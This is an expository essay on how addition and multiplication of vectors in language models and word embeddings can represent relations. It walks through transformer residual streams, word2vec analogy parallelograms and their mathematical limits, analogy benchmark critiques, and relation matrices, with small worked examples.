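# Can addition and multiplication on vectors carry meaning and relations?

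## What a vector space contains and what a relation requires

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Given the words "The capital of France is", a good one ranks "Paris" above every other continuation. The program turns each word into a list of numbers, called a vector, adds and multiplies these vectors through a stack of layers, and converts the final vector into a score for every word in its vocabulary. Both linear algebra and the philosophy of language bear on whether sums and products of vectors can encode a relation like "is the capital of", and whether encoding it would amount to meaning.

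Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, located the step at which such an answer appears. They gave GPT-2 Medium, a small model by today's standards, the capital of France as an example and then asked it for the capital of Poland. After each layer they converted the running vector into a ranking of words, which the model normally does only at the end. After layer 18 the top word was "Poland". Layer 19 added one vector to the running vector, and the top word became "Warsaw". The running vector changes only by addition from the first layer to the last, but computing what to add also takes multiplication, which can mean several different operations.

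### Addition and three kinds of multiplication

A vector space is any set of objects that one can add together and scale by a number, under the familiar rules of arithmetic. For example, vectors with two entries add entry by entry, so (2, 1) + (1, 3) = (3, 4).

The simplest multiplication is scaling, which multiplies a vector by a number, as in 3 × (2, 1) = (6, 3). It stretches, shrinks or reverses the vector. Addition and scaling alone can express a relation as a fixed vector added to the subject, which moves every subject by the same amount. The well-known analogy "man is to king as woman is to queen" relies on this kind of shift.

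Multiplying a vector by a fixed matrix can represent relations that adding a fixed vector cannot. A matrix is a table of numbers. Each row produces one entry of the result, which is the sum of the row's entries multiplied by the matching entries of the vector. The matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) swaps the two entries of any vector. Suppose Anna is (1, 0), Ben is (0, 1), and they are married. The swap takes Anna to Ben and Ben to Anna, as "is married to" should. No single added vector does both. Adding (−1, 1) takes Anna to Ben, but it takes Ben to (−1, 2), which represents no one. However, applying several fixed matrices in a row is the same as applying a single matrix, their product, so a hundred layers that only multiply by fixed matrices can do no more than one such layer.

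In the remaining kind, one vector multiplies another and both vary with the input. The inner product adds up the products of matching entries and gives a number, so (2, 1) · (1, 3) = 2 + 3 = 5. Other versions keep the products separate and give a vector or a table. In every version, one part of the input can control how another part affects the output. Suppose a system receives a vector s for a country and a vector r for a relation, and can only compute As + Br with fixed matrices A and B. Switching the relation from "capital" to "language" then changes the output by the same vector for every country, so "Paris" minus "French" must equal "Tokyo" minus "Japanese". This constraint holds for every choice of A and B, but multiplying s and r together removes it.

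Real networks also contain steps other than ordinary addition and multiplication. A common one is ReLU, which replaces every negative entry with zero. This is the same as multiplying each entry by 1 or 0 according to its sign. For any given pattern of ones and zeros, the ReLU layer is an affine map, meaning that it multiplies its input by a fixed matrix and may add a constant vector. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) reports how many patterns occurred in a two-layer network of 104,448 parameters that tracks nested brackets. Across 220,738 sample inputs, there were 67,313 different patterns in the first layer and 145,834 in the second. Because the matrix changes with the input, the argument about As + Br does not carry over to a whole trained network.

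### How a transformer passes vectors along

The transformer, the design behind most current language models, combines all of these operations. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each, called its embedding. Each layer then computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them. At any point, a token's vector is the sum of its original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

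The total at a given layer and position is called a hidden state. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) defines the term more narrowly, as the vector the transformer computes from the text up to a given position. In work on relations, the term usually covers the vectors at intermediate layers too.

Attention moves information between positions. One fixed matrix turns each hidden state into a "query" and another turns it into a "key". The inner product of the query at one position with the key at another gives a score, and the softmax function converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one. Each position then receives a weighted sum of vectors that a third matrix computes from the hidden states at the other positions. In the sentence about France, information at "France" can reach "is" this way, where the prediction happens. The score is a product of two vectors that both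 depend on the text, and As + Br contains no such product.

A feed-forward block, often called an MLP, follows attention. It processes each position separately. It multiplies the hidden state x by a matrix A, applies a nonlinear function σ such as ReLU, multiplies by a second matrix B, and adds the result, Bσ(Ax), to the stream. In the Warsaw example, a block of this type produced the decisive vector.

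At the output, the model scores each token by the inner product of the final hidden state with an output vector for that token. Many models keep separate tables of input and output vectors, so "the vector for Paris" could mean either one. *Representational Capacity* (2026) compares the two in such models and finds them largely orthogonal (at right angles).

The entries of all these matrices are the model's weights, which are set during training and do not change with the prompt. Together with the embeddings, they make up the model's parametric memory, as distinct from the information in the prompt. Merullo and colleagues found that removing a set of the later feed-forward blocks did comparatively little harm when the answer was in the prompt, but that those blocks were crucial when the model had to recall it. Researchers disagree about where in parametric memory facts are stored. On a common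 account, the matrices store them. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) develops an alternative in which the learned embeddings carry the relational structure and the feed-forward block only selects from it.

### A vector on its own

A bare vector space has only addition and scaling. Lengths and angles require an inner product as well. Borbély points out in *Language Modeling with Matrix Embeddings* that addition alone lets one compute "Volga − Russia" but gives no way to compare the result with the words in the vocabulary.

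A vector space also has no preferred axes. A basis is a set of vectors that can be scaled and added to produce each vector in the space in exactly one way. The pair (1, 0) and (0, 1) is a basis of the plane, and so is the pair (1, 0) and (1, 1). For any two bases, some invertible matrix, meaning one whose effect another matrix can undo, maps the first to the second. If the columns of P are the first basis and the columns of P′ are the second, that matrix is P′P⁻¹. Such a map preserves every sum, so if c = a + b before it is applied, the same holds after, but lengths and angles generally change. An invertible matrix can also map any nonzero vector to any other nonzero vector, so nothing about the list (0.3, −1.2) alone could make it the vector for Paris.

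A small example shows that a change of coordinates can leave a prediction unchanged. Suppose the final hidden state is (2, 1) and the output vectors are (1, 1) for "Paris" and (1, −1) for "Rome". The scores are 3 and 1, which softmax turns into about 88% and 12%. Applying the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) to the hidden state gives (3, 1). Applying the compensating matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (−1, 1), to the output vectors gives (1, 0) for "Paris" and (1, −2) for "Rome". The scores are again 3 and 1, so the prediction is the same, even though the two output vectors are no longer at right angles.

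In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) study models that give identical probabilities for every next token. Earlier work had shown that an invertible linear map relates the hidden states of two such models if they have the same number of dimensions and if the hidden states and the differences between output vectors each span the whole space. A parallelogram of word vectors in one model is then also a parallelogram in the other. Marconato and colleagues drop both conditions and show that the match then holds only for the part of each vector that affects the scores. The rest can differ freely, so a parallelogram in one model may be distorted in the other.

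Inside a transformer, fewer changes of basis leave the output unchanged, because each layer rescales its input by a measure of the vector's length. Only orthogonal matrices still work. These are the rotations and reflections, which keep all lengths and inner products. *QuaRot* (2024) sketches the theorem that rotating the vectors between blocks and adjusting the weights to match leaves the output unchanged. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains why for a block of the form Bσ(Ax). Replacing x by Rx, A by ARᵀ and B by RB, where Rᵀ undoes the rotation R, gives ARᵀRx = Ax. The nonlinear function σ therefore receives the same input as before, and the block's output is rotated by R, which matches the next block's adjusted weights. LayerNorm, an older form of rescaling, breaks this symmetry because it subtracts the average of the entries, which singles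 out the direction (1, 1, …, 1).

*Privacy from Symmetry* (Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues, 2026) uses this freedom to protect privacy. A user rotates the embeddings with a secret matrix and sends them to a server, which runs all the layers in rotated coordinates. The method needs a slightly modified normalization step. In tests on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, attackers' success rate at recovering a token within ten guesses fell from over 35% to at most 1.3%, while perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by only 0.4%. The server still had access to lengths, distances between vectors, repeated tokens and attention scores. Rotation preserves all of these, and the model runs well on them.

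The same freedom seems to show up in trained models. McCann compared nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small open model, that differed only in their random seed. A dictionary of features fitted to one copy's hidden states described another copy's worse than a constant guess would. A single rotation, fitted on one batch of data, restored the dictionary almost to its original accuracy. This is a one-author preprint, and nobody has repeated the test on models above ten billion parameters. However, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, report that some coordinates do stand out in trained models. They tentatively attribute this to the Adam training algorithm, which adjusts the step size for each coordinate separately.

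That exception concerns how training affects the axes, and it doesn't give any entry a meaning of its own. A vector carries information through its position relative to other vectors and through the operations that act on it. Any relations in a network must therefore be in those positions and operations.

### What a relation demands

In logic, a relation is a set of ordered pairs. The usual notation for a single fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris). *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) writes the same fact with the inverse relation, as (Paris, "capital city of", France), so the subject and object are swapped. Connecting triples with a network requires choosing vectors for their parts. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) represents the subject by the hidden state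 at its last token, and the object by the final-layer hidden state from which the model predicts the object's first token.

Relations differ in their formal properties, and each property makes its own demand on the arithmetic.

| Property | Example | What the arithmetic must allow |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Clara is a parent of Dan, so Dan is not a parent of Clara | Exchanging the two vectors changes the verdict |
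| Symmetry | France borders Spain, so Spain borders France | Exchanging them changes nothing |
| Transitivity | Paris is in France and France is in Europe, so Paris is in Europe | Two true steps guarantee a third |
| Several objects | France borders Spain, Italy and Belgium | One subject leads to more than one answer |
| Composition | The mother of the wife of x | The result of one relation serves as input to the next |

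The plain inner product cannot represent the direction of a relation, because a · b always equals b · a. Putting a matrix between the two vectors can fix this. For example, if Clara is (1, 0), Dan is (0, 1) and the matrix M has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), then Clara · (M Dan) is 1 and Dan · (M Clara) is 0. Attention scores have this form, because queries and keys come from different matrices.

A relation with several correct objects is awkward for any rule that returns one vector, but that vector can still score all of them highly. If the output vectors for Spain, Italy and Japan are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), the single vector (1, 1) gives them scores of 1, 1 and −2, so Spain and Italy, which both border France, rank above Japan. A given mechanism in a trained model may or may not use this. Merullo and colleagues found their additive step only in one-to-one relations, such as a country and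 its capital.

The result of composing relations depends on their order. The mother of someone's father is not the father of their mother, yet adding a "mother" vector and a "father" vector gives the same result in either order. Matrices can distinguish the two, because the product of two matrices generally depends on their order. Ravfogel and colleagues treat each relation as a function from subjects to subjects, and a chain such as "the mother of the wife of x" as one function applied to the result of another. For their proofs, they assume that every subject has exactly one answer and that no two subjects share an answer. This fails when a mother has more than one child or a country borders several others.

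### Three questions and four doubts

Whether vectors can carry a given relation is a mathematical question, and a working construction, like the small ones above, is enough to show that they can. The construction proves little about whether trained networks carry relations this way, because training may have found another solution. Testing that requires measuring hidden states and changing them to see what happens to the output. Even showing that trained networks do carry relations this way would leave open whether the result is meaning or only bookkeeping that people find meaningful.

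Four doubts are common. The first is that sums lose order. Borbély notes that "Chinese" plus "river" is the same vector as "river" plus "Chinese". The second is that there seem to be too few dimensions. Elhage and colleagues estimated in 2021 that, at the middle of a 50-layer transformer, about a hundred times as many neurons feed into the residual stream as the stream has dimensions. The third is that nobody wrote the relations in, because training only adjusts weights to improve predictions of the next token. The fourth and most basic is that numbers are not about anything, so no arrangement of them could be about Paris.

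## Relations as differences between vectors

The simplest way to represent a relation with arithmetic is as one vector r, where subject + r = object for every subject. If r stands for "capital", then France + r should be Paris and Poland + r should be Warsaw. Paris − France and Warsaw − Poland then both equal r, so the four vectors are the corners of a parallelogram.

Suppose each word vector has two entries. The first is 1 for male and −1 for female, and the second is 2 for royal and 0 for common. Then man is (1, 0), woman is (−1, 0), king is (1, 2) and queen is (−1, 2). Subtracting man from woman gives (−2, 0), and adding this difference to king gives (−1, 2), which is queen.

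Trained vectors have hundreds of unlabelled entries, and the sum almost never equals a word's vector exactly. The usual answer is therefore the word whose vector has the highest cosine with the sum. The cosine is the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

### The results of 2013

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, examined the word vectors inside a recurrent neural network, a type of language model older than the transformer. They found that each relation had a characteristic difference vector, and that king − man + woman was very close to queen, although nobody had trained the network on analogies. Mikolov, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, presented two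 ways to learn such vectors with much less computation, which took less than a day on a very large body of text. These methods became known as word2vec, after their software. GloVe, a related method from 2014, fits vectors directly to a table of how often words occur together.

This work produced two sets of test questions of the form "a is to a* as b is to what?" One has 8,000 questions about grammatical relations, such as that between good and best. The other, known as the Google set, has 19,544 questions about 14 relations, half of them grammatical and half about matters such as capitals, currencies and family terms. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, trained word2vec on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and took each answer from a vocabulary of about 190,000 words. Adding the difference vector gave the right word for 54.0%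 of the grammatical questions and 62.7% of the Google set.

### Why training produces parallelograms

The linguist J. R. Firth held in 1957 that a word's meaning is defined by the words that appear around it, and *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) traces all the standard embedding methods back to this idea. Word2vec applies it by training on pairs of words that occur within a few positions of each other in a text and on pairs drawn at random. Each word has a vector w, used when it is the target word, and a vector c, used when it is in another word's context. Training raises the inner product w · c for real pairs and lowers it for random ones.

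A short calculation gives the value at which these two pressures balance. Let P be the frequency of a particular pair in the text, Q the frequency with which random drawing would produce it, and x the inner product w · c. The pair adds

P log(1 + e^(−x)) + Q log(1 + e^x)

to the total error. The slope of this expression is (Qe^x − P) / (1 + e^x), which is zero when e^x = P/Q. The best inner product is therefore log(P/Q), the logarithm of how many times more often than chance the two words meet. Statisticians call this number the pointwise mutual information, or PMI. In another paper of 2014, Levy and Goldberg drew the conclusion that word2vec approximately factorises the PMI table. That is, it approximates a table with a row and a column for every word by the product of two much thinner matrices, one holding the vectors w and the other the vectors c.

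The logarithm turns regularities in text into parallelograms. Suppose three context words occur near man, woman, king and queen at the following multiples of their average rate.

| Context word | man | woman | king | queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| her | 1/2 | 2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| throne | 1/4 | 1/4 | 4 | 4 |
| tiara | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Going from man to woman multiplies the three rates by 4, 1 and 4, and so does going from king to queen. In base-2 logarithms, man is (−1, −2, −2), woman is (1, −2, 0), king is (−1, 2, 0) and queen is (1, 2, 2), so both differences are (2, 0, 2). The rates themselves don't form a parallelogram, because the rate for "tiara" rises by 3/4 from man to woman and by 3 from king to queen.

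The same holds for the learned vectors. If the ratios match for every context word, (queen − king) · c equals (woman − man) · c for every context vector c, so queen − king − woman + man has a zero inner product with every c. When the context vectors span the whole space, only the zero vector has this property, so the parallelogram is exact.

Levy and Goldberg showed that the pattern is already in the counts. They built vectors without a neural network, using one entry for each of several hundred thousand contexts. Each entry held the PMI, or zero where the PMI was negative. Adding difference vectors answered 45.1% of the Google questions. With an improved rule for combining the similarities, these count vectors reached 68.2% and word2vec 66.7%. This largely answers the objection that nobody wrote the relations in. The people who wrote the text did so unintentionally, by using "her" and "tiara"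 in regular proportions, and training preserved those proportions.

### What the proofs assume

The derivation above requires the ratios to match for every context word and the vectors to reproduce the PMI table exactly. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, point out that the second condition never holds in practice, because the vectors have far fewer dimensions than an exact fit requires. The main theorem of *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* also assumes an exact fit, but the paper separately explains why some error does little harm. Other proofs assume that word vectors spread out evenly in all directions. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, reject this assumption because an even spread would make all the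 important independent patterns in the PMI table equally strong, whereas on Wikipedia their strengths vary widely.

Korchinski and colleagues instead model each word as a list of d yes-or-no attributes, such as feminine or royal, each of which independently affects which words it occurs with. How often two words occur together, relative to chance, is then a product with one factor per attribute, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per attribute. They prove that the table of these logarithms has rank at most d + 1, so vectors with d + 1 entries can fully reproduce it, and that each word's vector is an affine function of its attributes. Therefore, if the attributes of four words form a parallelogram, their vectors do too. In simulations with eight attributes, accuracy reached 100% once the vectors had eight dimensions, and it stayed high after the researchers added noise and deleted 85%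 of the words.

The model also explains why analogies between masculine and feminine words survive when one deletes every direct co-occurrence of such a pair, such as "king" with "queen". With eight attributes, there are 256 words and 65,536 entries in the table, and the deletion affects only 256 of those entries. All the others, such as those for "king" with "actress", still reflect the difference in gender. Korchinski and colleagues repeated the deletion on Wikipedia counts for each relation in the Google set and found little loss of accuracy. The relation is thus spread over the whole vocabulary. They concede that the model simplifies real language, in which a word like "bank" has several meanings and some attributes apply only within a category.

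### How the structure forms during training

Recent theory also describes how the vectors change during training. Karkada, Simon and colleagues replaced word2vec's error function with a close approximation that they could solve exactly. Its target is (P − Q) divided by the average of P and Q, which stays finite for words that never occur together, whereas their PMI is minus infinity. The researchers proved that the vectors acquire the independent patterns in the table of these values one at a time, strongest first, until all their dimensions are used. Word2vec itself behaved much the same way on two billion tokens of Wikipedia, and the strongest patterns corresponded to recognisable topics. However, *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes, for a simplified model of next-token training, a reweighted error function under which the network learns all the patterns at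 once.

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, asked how parallel the differences become. They trained a small linear network on objects with two attributes, shape and colour, and tracked the cosine between "red square − red circle" and "blue square − blue circle". In the language of the earlier example, this is the cosine between king − queen and man − woman. They derived its final value as

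(1 − q) / (1 + q), where q = √(ν_x ν_y).

Here ν_x measures how strong the interaction of shape and colour is in the network's inputs, relative to shape alone, and ν_y measures the same for the outputs it must learn. The interaction is whatever distinguishes red squares beyond being red and being square. If ν_x and ν_y are both 1/4, then q is 1/4 and the cosine settles at 0.6. The cosine reaches 1 only if the inputs or the outputs have no interaction.

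For words, an interaction would be anything that sets queens apart beyond being royal and female, and real text contains plenty of this. The formula therefore suggests approximate parallelograms, though it comes from a linear network with a simplified output layer, not a language model. In a deeper, nonlinear image network, Yang and colleagues saw the cosine rise and fall during training and level off well below 1.

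### What a fixed difference cannot represent

Some relations rule out an exact fit, however good the training is. The proofs take a line or two each.

If a vector r exactly represents a symmetric relation between a and b, then a + r = b and b + r = a. Substituting gives a + 2r = a, so r = 0 and a = b. For example, an exact vector for "borders" would put France and Spain at the same point.

If a relation r is transitive, then a + r = b and b + r = c imply a + r = c. So b = c, and r = 0. With "is located in", Paris, France and Europe would all have the same vector.

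If a relation r links one subject to several objects, those objects must all have the same vector. For example, if France + r = Spain and France + r = Italy, then Spain = Italy. Subjects that share an object must also have the same vector, such as Paris and Lyon with "is in France".

Dai (2020), in *Word2vec Conjecture and A Limitative Result*, proved more generally that any relation that returns to its starting point after a fixed number of steps must have the zero vector. For example, let r be the vector for "the day after". Seven steps lead from Monday back to Monday, so 7r = 0 and r = 0. The vectors for "two days after" and "three days after" are multiples of r, so they are also zero, and all three relations have the same vector. Antonyms return after two steps, since the opposite of the opposite of "hot" is "hot".

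Vectors learned from text arrange such cycles in a circle. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found that how often two months occur together depends mainly on the interval between them. They proved that vectors trained on such statistics vary as sines and cosines of the time of year. Their predictions matched both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal vectors of a large language model. The circle persisted even after they removed every sentence that mentions two months. On a circle, the difference between one month and the next turns by 30 degrees each time, so February − January points the opposite way from August − July. The twelve differences add up to zero, so the best single vector for "next month" is the zero vector, as Dai's proof requires. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in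 *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extended the theory to other symmetries, including that of a spherical arrangement of celestial objects in language models.

So the limits apply to adding a fixed vector, not to vectors in general. A 30-degree rotation takes each month to the next, and Dai names invertible matrices as the solution.

### Accepting near misses

Most applications don't need exact equality. Researchers who work on knowledge graphs, which are databases of triples, adopted the scheme with a looser standard. In TransE, which Antoine Bordes and colleagues published in 2013, every entity and every relation has a vector, and a triple scores well if the length of s + r − o is small, even if it isn't zero. Training compares a true triple with a copy whose subject or object has been replaced by a random entity, and adjusts the vectors until this length is smaller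 for the true triple by a set margin.

Accepting an approximate match helps when a subject has several objects. Let France be (0, 0) and the vector r for "borders" be (1, 0), with Spain at (1, 0.3), Italy at (1, −0.3) and Japan at (4, 0). Spain and Italy are each 0.3 from France + r, while Japan is 3 away. Any cut-off between 0.3 and 3 separates the two neighbours from Japan, and Spain and Italy can still have different vectors.

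Symmetric relations gain much less. Suppose every true triple misses by at most ε. Adding the two misses, a + r − b and b + r − a, gives 2r, so r is at most ε long. Subtracting them gives 2(a − b), so a and b lie within ε of each other. A relation vector that short has almost no effect, so France itself scores about as well as Spain as a neighbour of France, and two different symmetric relations, such as "borders" and "is at war with", give nearly the same score to every pair. For transitive relations, a similar calculation shows that r is at most 3ε long. In the example above, Spain + r is (2, 0.3), which is about 2 away from France, so the system would accept "France borders Spain" but reject "Spain borders France".

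The scheme therefore suits one-to-one relations with a direction, such as country and capital. Merullo and colleagues found their additive step in relations of this kind.

### How good is the evidence from analogy tests?

The standard procedure bars the program from answering with any of the three words in the question. Suppose woman − man is (0.4, 0) but queen − king is (1, 0). Then king + (woman − man) lies 0.4 from king and 0.6 from queen, so the nearest word is king. With king excluded, the program answers queen, which counts as correct even though one difference is two and a half times as long as the other. Even if the difference vector were zero, the program could still answer correctly. It would return the nearest neighbour of the word to which the difference is added, and the nearest neighbour of "apple" may well be "apples".

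Levy and Goldberg's algebra supports this deflationary reading. If all vectors have length 1, the best answer to "a is to a* as b is to what?" is the word x with the highest value of

cos(x, b) − cos(x, a) + cos(x, a*).

So king − man + woman amounts to a search for a word that resembles king and woman but not man. To see how much the difference vector alone contributes, they also tried a rule that ignores nearness and depends only on whether x − b points in the same direction as a* − a. They compared the rules on the two question sets and on SemEval, a task in which the program ranks several dozen given word pairs by how well they exemplify a relation. The figures below are for word2vec.

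| Rule | Grammatical questions | Google set | SemEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the difference | 54.0% | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Match the direction only | 9.3% | 14.5% | 44.8% |
| Multiply and divide the similarities | 59.1% | 66.7% | 38.7% |

Direction alone mostly fails when the candidates are the whole vocabulary. For "man is to woman as king is to what?" it tends to find feminine words unrelated to royalty. The headline results therefore depend in large part on nearness to king. On SemEval, where the candidates are already related to the question, direction alone beats the full rule, so the difference vector does contain information about the relation.

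When similarities are added, one large difference can outweigh the others. Asked "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?", the program answered Mosul. Iraq had the higher cosine with England, 0.153 against 0.130, but Mosul's lead in cosine with Baghdad was larger, 0.755 against 0.631. Multiplying the similarities with Baghdad and England and dividing by the similarity with London weakens this effect, and the answer becomes Iraq. Another common error was giving the same wrong answer to many questions. Word2vec wrongly returned "Fresno" 82 times when asked which state a city is in. Wrong answers that recurred ten or more times within a relation made up 39% of all its errors.

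Accuracy also depends heavily on the relation. With the multiplicative rule, word2vec got 90.5% on the capitals of well-known countries and 76.5% on family terms, but 24.3% on turning adjectives into adverbs and 14.6% on currencies. The Google set combines every word pair in a relation with every other, so a relation with twice as many pairs has about four times as many questions. It also has about four times the weight in the overall score, which counts each question equally. A test with a different mix of relations can therefore give a very different score. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of GloVe, which had a reported accuracy of 75% on an early analogy test but under 30% on BATS, a larger test set that Gladkova and colleagues introduced in 2016. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear structure has a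 definite meaning only for a stated model, data set and feature.

Defenders can answer part of this criticism well. Excluding three words still leaves about 190,000 candidates, so 62.7% is far above chance, although the fairer comparison is with the nearest neighbour of b. The co-occurrence theory also predicts the uneven results across relations. Making a word feminine changes how often other words appear near it in much the same way for "king" as for "actor", so the ratios match. There is no similar reason for these frequencies to differ between "yen" and "Japan" by the same factors as between "peso" and "Mexico". The low BATS score does refute the idea that a fixed difference is the general form of a relation in word embeddings, but the SemEval result and the Wikipedia counts support the narrower claim that some relations come close to this form.

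### Human judgements and the rules of distance

The psychologists David Rumelhart and Adele Abrahamson used the parallelogram in 1973, before word embeddings existed, as a model of how people solve analogies. In 1977 Amos Tversky objected to every theory that treats similarity as nearness in a space. The distance from A to B is the same as from B to A, yet people judge North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea. Distances also obey the triangle inequality, which means the distance from A to C cannot exceed the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. As a counterexample, Tversky noted that Jamaica resembles Cuba, because both are Caribbean islands, and Cuba resembled the Soviet Union in its politics, but Jamaica hardly resembled the Soviet Union.

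The same objection applies to relations. If the dissimilarity of two word pairs is the length of (b − a) − (d − c), then swapping the pairs cannot change it, and the triangle rule applies to pairs as it does to words. *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (2017) compared this model, using word2vec and GloVe vectors, with human judgements. Participants compared word pairs from ten types of relation, producing a data set of over 5,000 comparisons. The vector differences matched human judgement well for some types of relation and poorly for others. In further experiments, people's judgements sometimes depended on which pair came first and sometimes violated the triangle rule.

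Violations of the triangle inequality support this objection less strongly than asymmetry does, because ratings have no natural zero and adding a constant to all of them can remove the violations. For example, dissimilarities of 1, 1 and 5 violate the inequality, but adding 3 to each gives 4, 4 and 8, which satisfy it. No constant can remove an asymmetry, so a model that equates human similarity with distance is wrong on that point.

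Vectors can still produce such judgements if a system compares them by something other than distance. Let Jamaica be (2, 0), Cuba (1, 1) and the Soviet Union (0, 2). The inner product is 2 for Jamaica and Cuba, 2 for Cuba and the Soviet Union, and 0 for Jamaica and the Soviet Union, which is the pattern in Tversky's example. Suppose softmax then converts the inner products into a choice between the other two countries. Starting from Jamaica, the probability of choosing Cuba is 88%, but starting from Cuba, the probability of choosing Jamaica is only 50%, because Cuba has two equally good matches and Jamaica has one. Language models also use inner products and softmax to score the next token, so the human data are evidence against measuring similarity by distance, not against using vectors.

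## Relations as matrices

Multiplying by a matrix that rotates vectors by 30 degrees can represent "the next month", which adding a fixed vector cannot do. Matrices can represent every two-place relation among a finite number of things.

### A table of zeros and ones

The proof gives each entity its own dimension. In a family of four, let Ada be (1, 0, 0, 0), Bill (0, 1, 0, 0), Cora (0, 0, 1, 0) and Dev (0, 0, 0, 1). Programmers call vectors with a single 1 "one-hot". A relation is a square table with a column for each subject and a row for each object. An entry is 1 if the relation holds between the two and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose Ada is Bill's parent, and Bill is the parent of Cora and Dev. The table P for "is a parent of" looks like this.

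| | Ada | Bill | Cora | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ada** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Bill** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Cora** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Dev** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying P by a person's vector returns that person's column. For Bill it returns (0, 0, 1, 1), the sum of Cora's and Dev's vectors, so a subject can have several objects. For Cora, who has no children, it returns all zeros. Swapping the rows and columns of P gives its transpose, Pᵀ, the table for the converse relation "is a child of", which takes Cora to Bill.

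Multiplying two tables composes their relations. Applying P to Ada gives Bill, and applying P again gives Cora plus Dev, Ada's two grandchildren. P² combines both steps, so it is the table for "is a grandparent of". Its only 1s are in Ada's column, in the rows for Cora and Dev. P³ contains only zeros, because nobody in this family has a great-grandchild. In larger families an entry can exceed 1, because the product counts the routes between two people. Any entry above zero means the relation holds.

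Tables also capture the other formal properties of relations. A table equals its transpose if the relation is symmetric and differs from it if the relation is directed. For a transitive relation such as "is an ancestor of", the squared table has nonzero entries only where the original has them. Composing relations can produce unwanted entries, though. Going from Cora up to her parent with Pᵀ and back down with P gives Cora plus Dev, so PPᵀ makes Cora her own sibling. The correct table for "is a sibling of" is PPᵀ with zeros on the diagonal.

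However, this is only a lookup table. With a million entities, each relation needs a matrix with a trillion entries, nearly all zero, and filling in one entry gives no information about the others. One-hot vectors are also all equally far apart, so the vector for France is no closer to the vector for Spain than to the vector for a teapot. The construction shows that multiplication can represent relations, but a useful system would have to use far fewer dimensions and correctly infer facts that nobody had entered.

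The same reasoning limits what a good fit can prove. A set of vectors is linearly independent if none of them is a weighted sum of the others. For any choice of outputs, some matrix then maps each vector exactly to its chosen output. Hidden states in GPT-J, an open language model with six billion parameters, have 4,096 entries, so the hidden states of 24 countries are very likely to be independent. If they are, one matrix maps each country to its capital, and another maps each country to a randomly chosen capital. Fitting known facts is evidence of structure only if the matrix has little freedom or also works for subjects that weren't used to build it.

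### Learning the vectors and the matrices together

In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network on two family trees, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. The network received a person and a relation as one-hot vectors and had to output the related person. Between input and output, it represented each person with only six units. Paccanaro and Hinton (2000) recount in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding* that one unit came to encode nationality, another the generation and a third the branch of the family, although the training data did not label these categories. But the network generalised poorly, typically making one or two errors when only four of the 112 facts were left out of training. It could also use different features for the same person as subject and as object.

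Their own method, linear relational embedding, gives each entity one vector, whether it is a subject or an object, and each relation one square matrix. Training adjusts all of these at once, so that for every fact the matrix R takes the subject's vector a close to the object's vector b. Minimising the distance between Ra and b isn't enough, because making every vector zero would reduce all the distances to zero. The method instead maximises the probability

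exp(−‖Ra − b‖²) / Σ exp(−‖Ra − v‖²),

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector and the sum runs over all entities v. This is softmax applied to squared distances, so b must be nearer to Ra than the other entities are. If the squared distance is 1 for the right answer and 4 for the only alternative, the probability is about 95%.

In *Learning Distributed Representations by Mapping Concepts and Relations into a Linear Space*, Paccanaro and Hinton tested the matrices on clock-like arithmetic, using the numbers 0 to 9 and nine operations from −4 to +4, with results wrapping round so that 9 + 3 = 2. They trained the system on 70 of the 90 possible facts, using vectors of only two entries, and it then answered all 90 correctly. The ten numbers lay on a circle, and the matrices were close to rotations, apart from a stretch. The numbers were in the order 0, 7, 4, 1 and so on, so "+3" turned the circle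 by 36 degrees and "+1" by −108 degrees. These angles are consistent because three turns of −108 degrees end in the same place as one of 36. By Dai's proof, a fixed difference vector for any of these operations would have to be zero.

With ordinary addition and subtraction on the numbers 1 to 50, the vectors formed a spiral, and training on 330 of the 430 valid facts was enough for the system to get all 430 right. The system also placed sums outside its range sensibly, putting 49 + 3 at almost the same point as 48 + 4 and 50 + 2, on the continuation of the spiral. When the problem also included multiplication and division, the vectors needed three dimensions instead of two.

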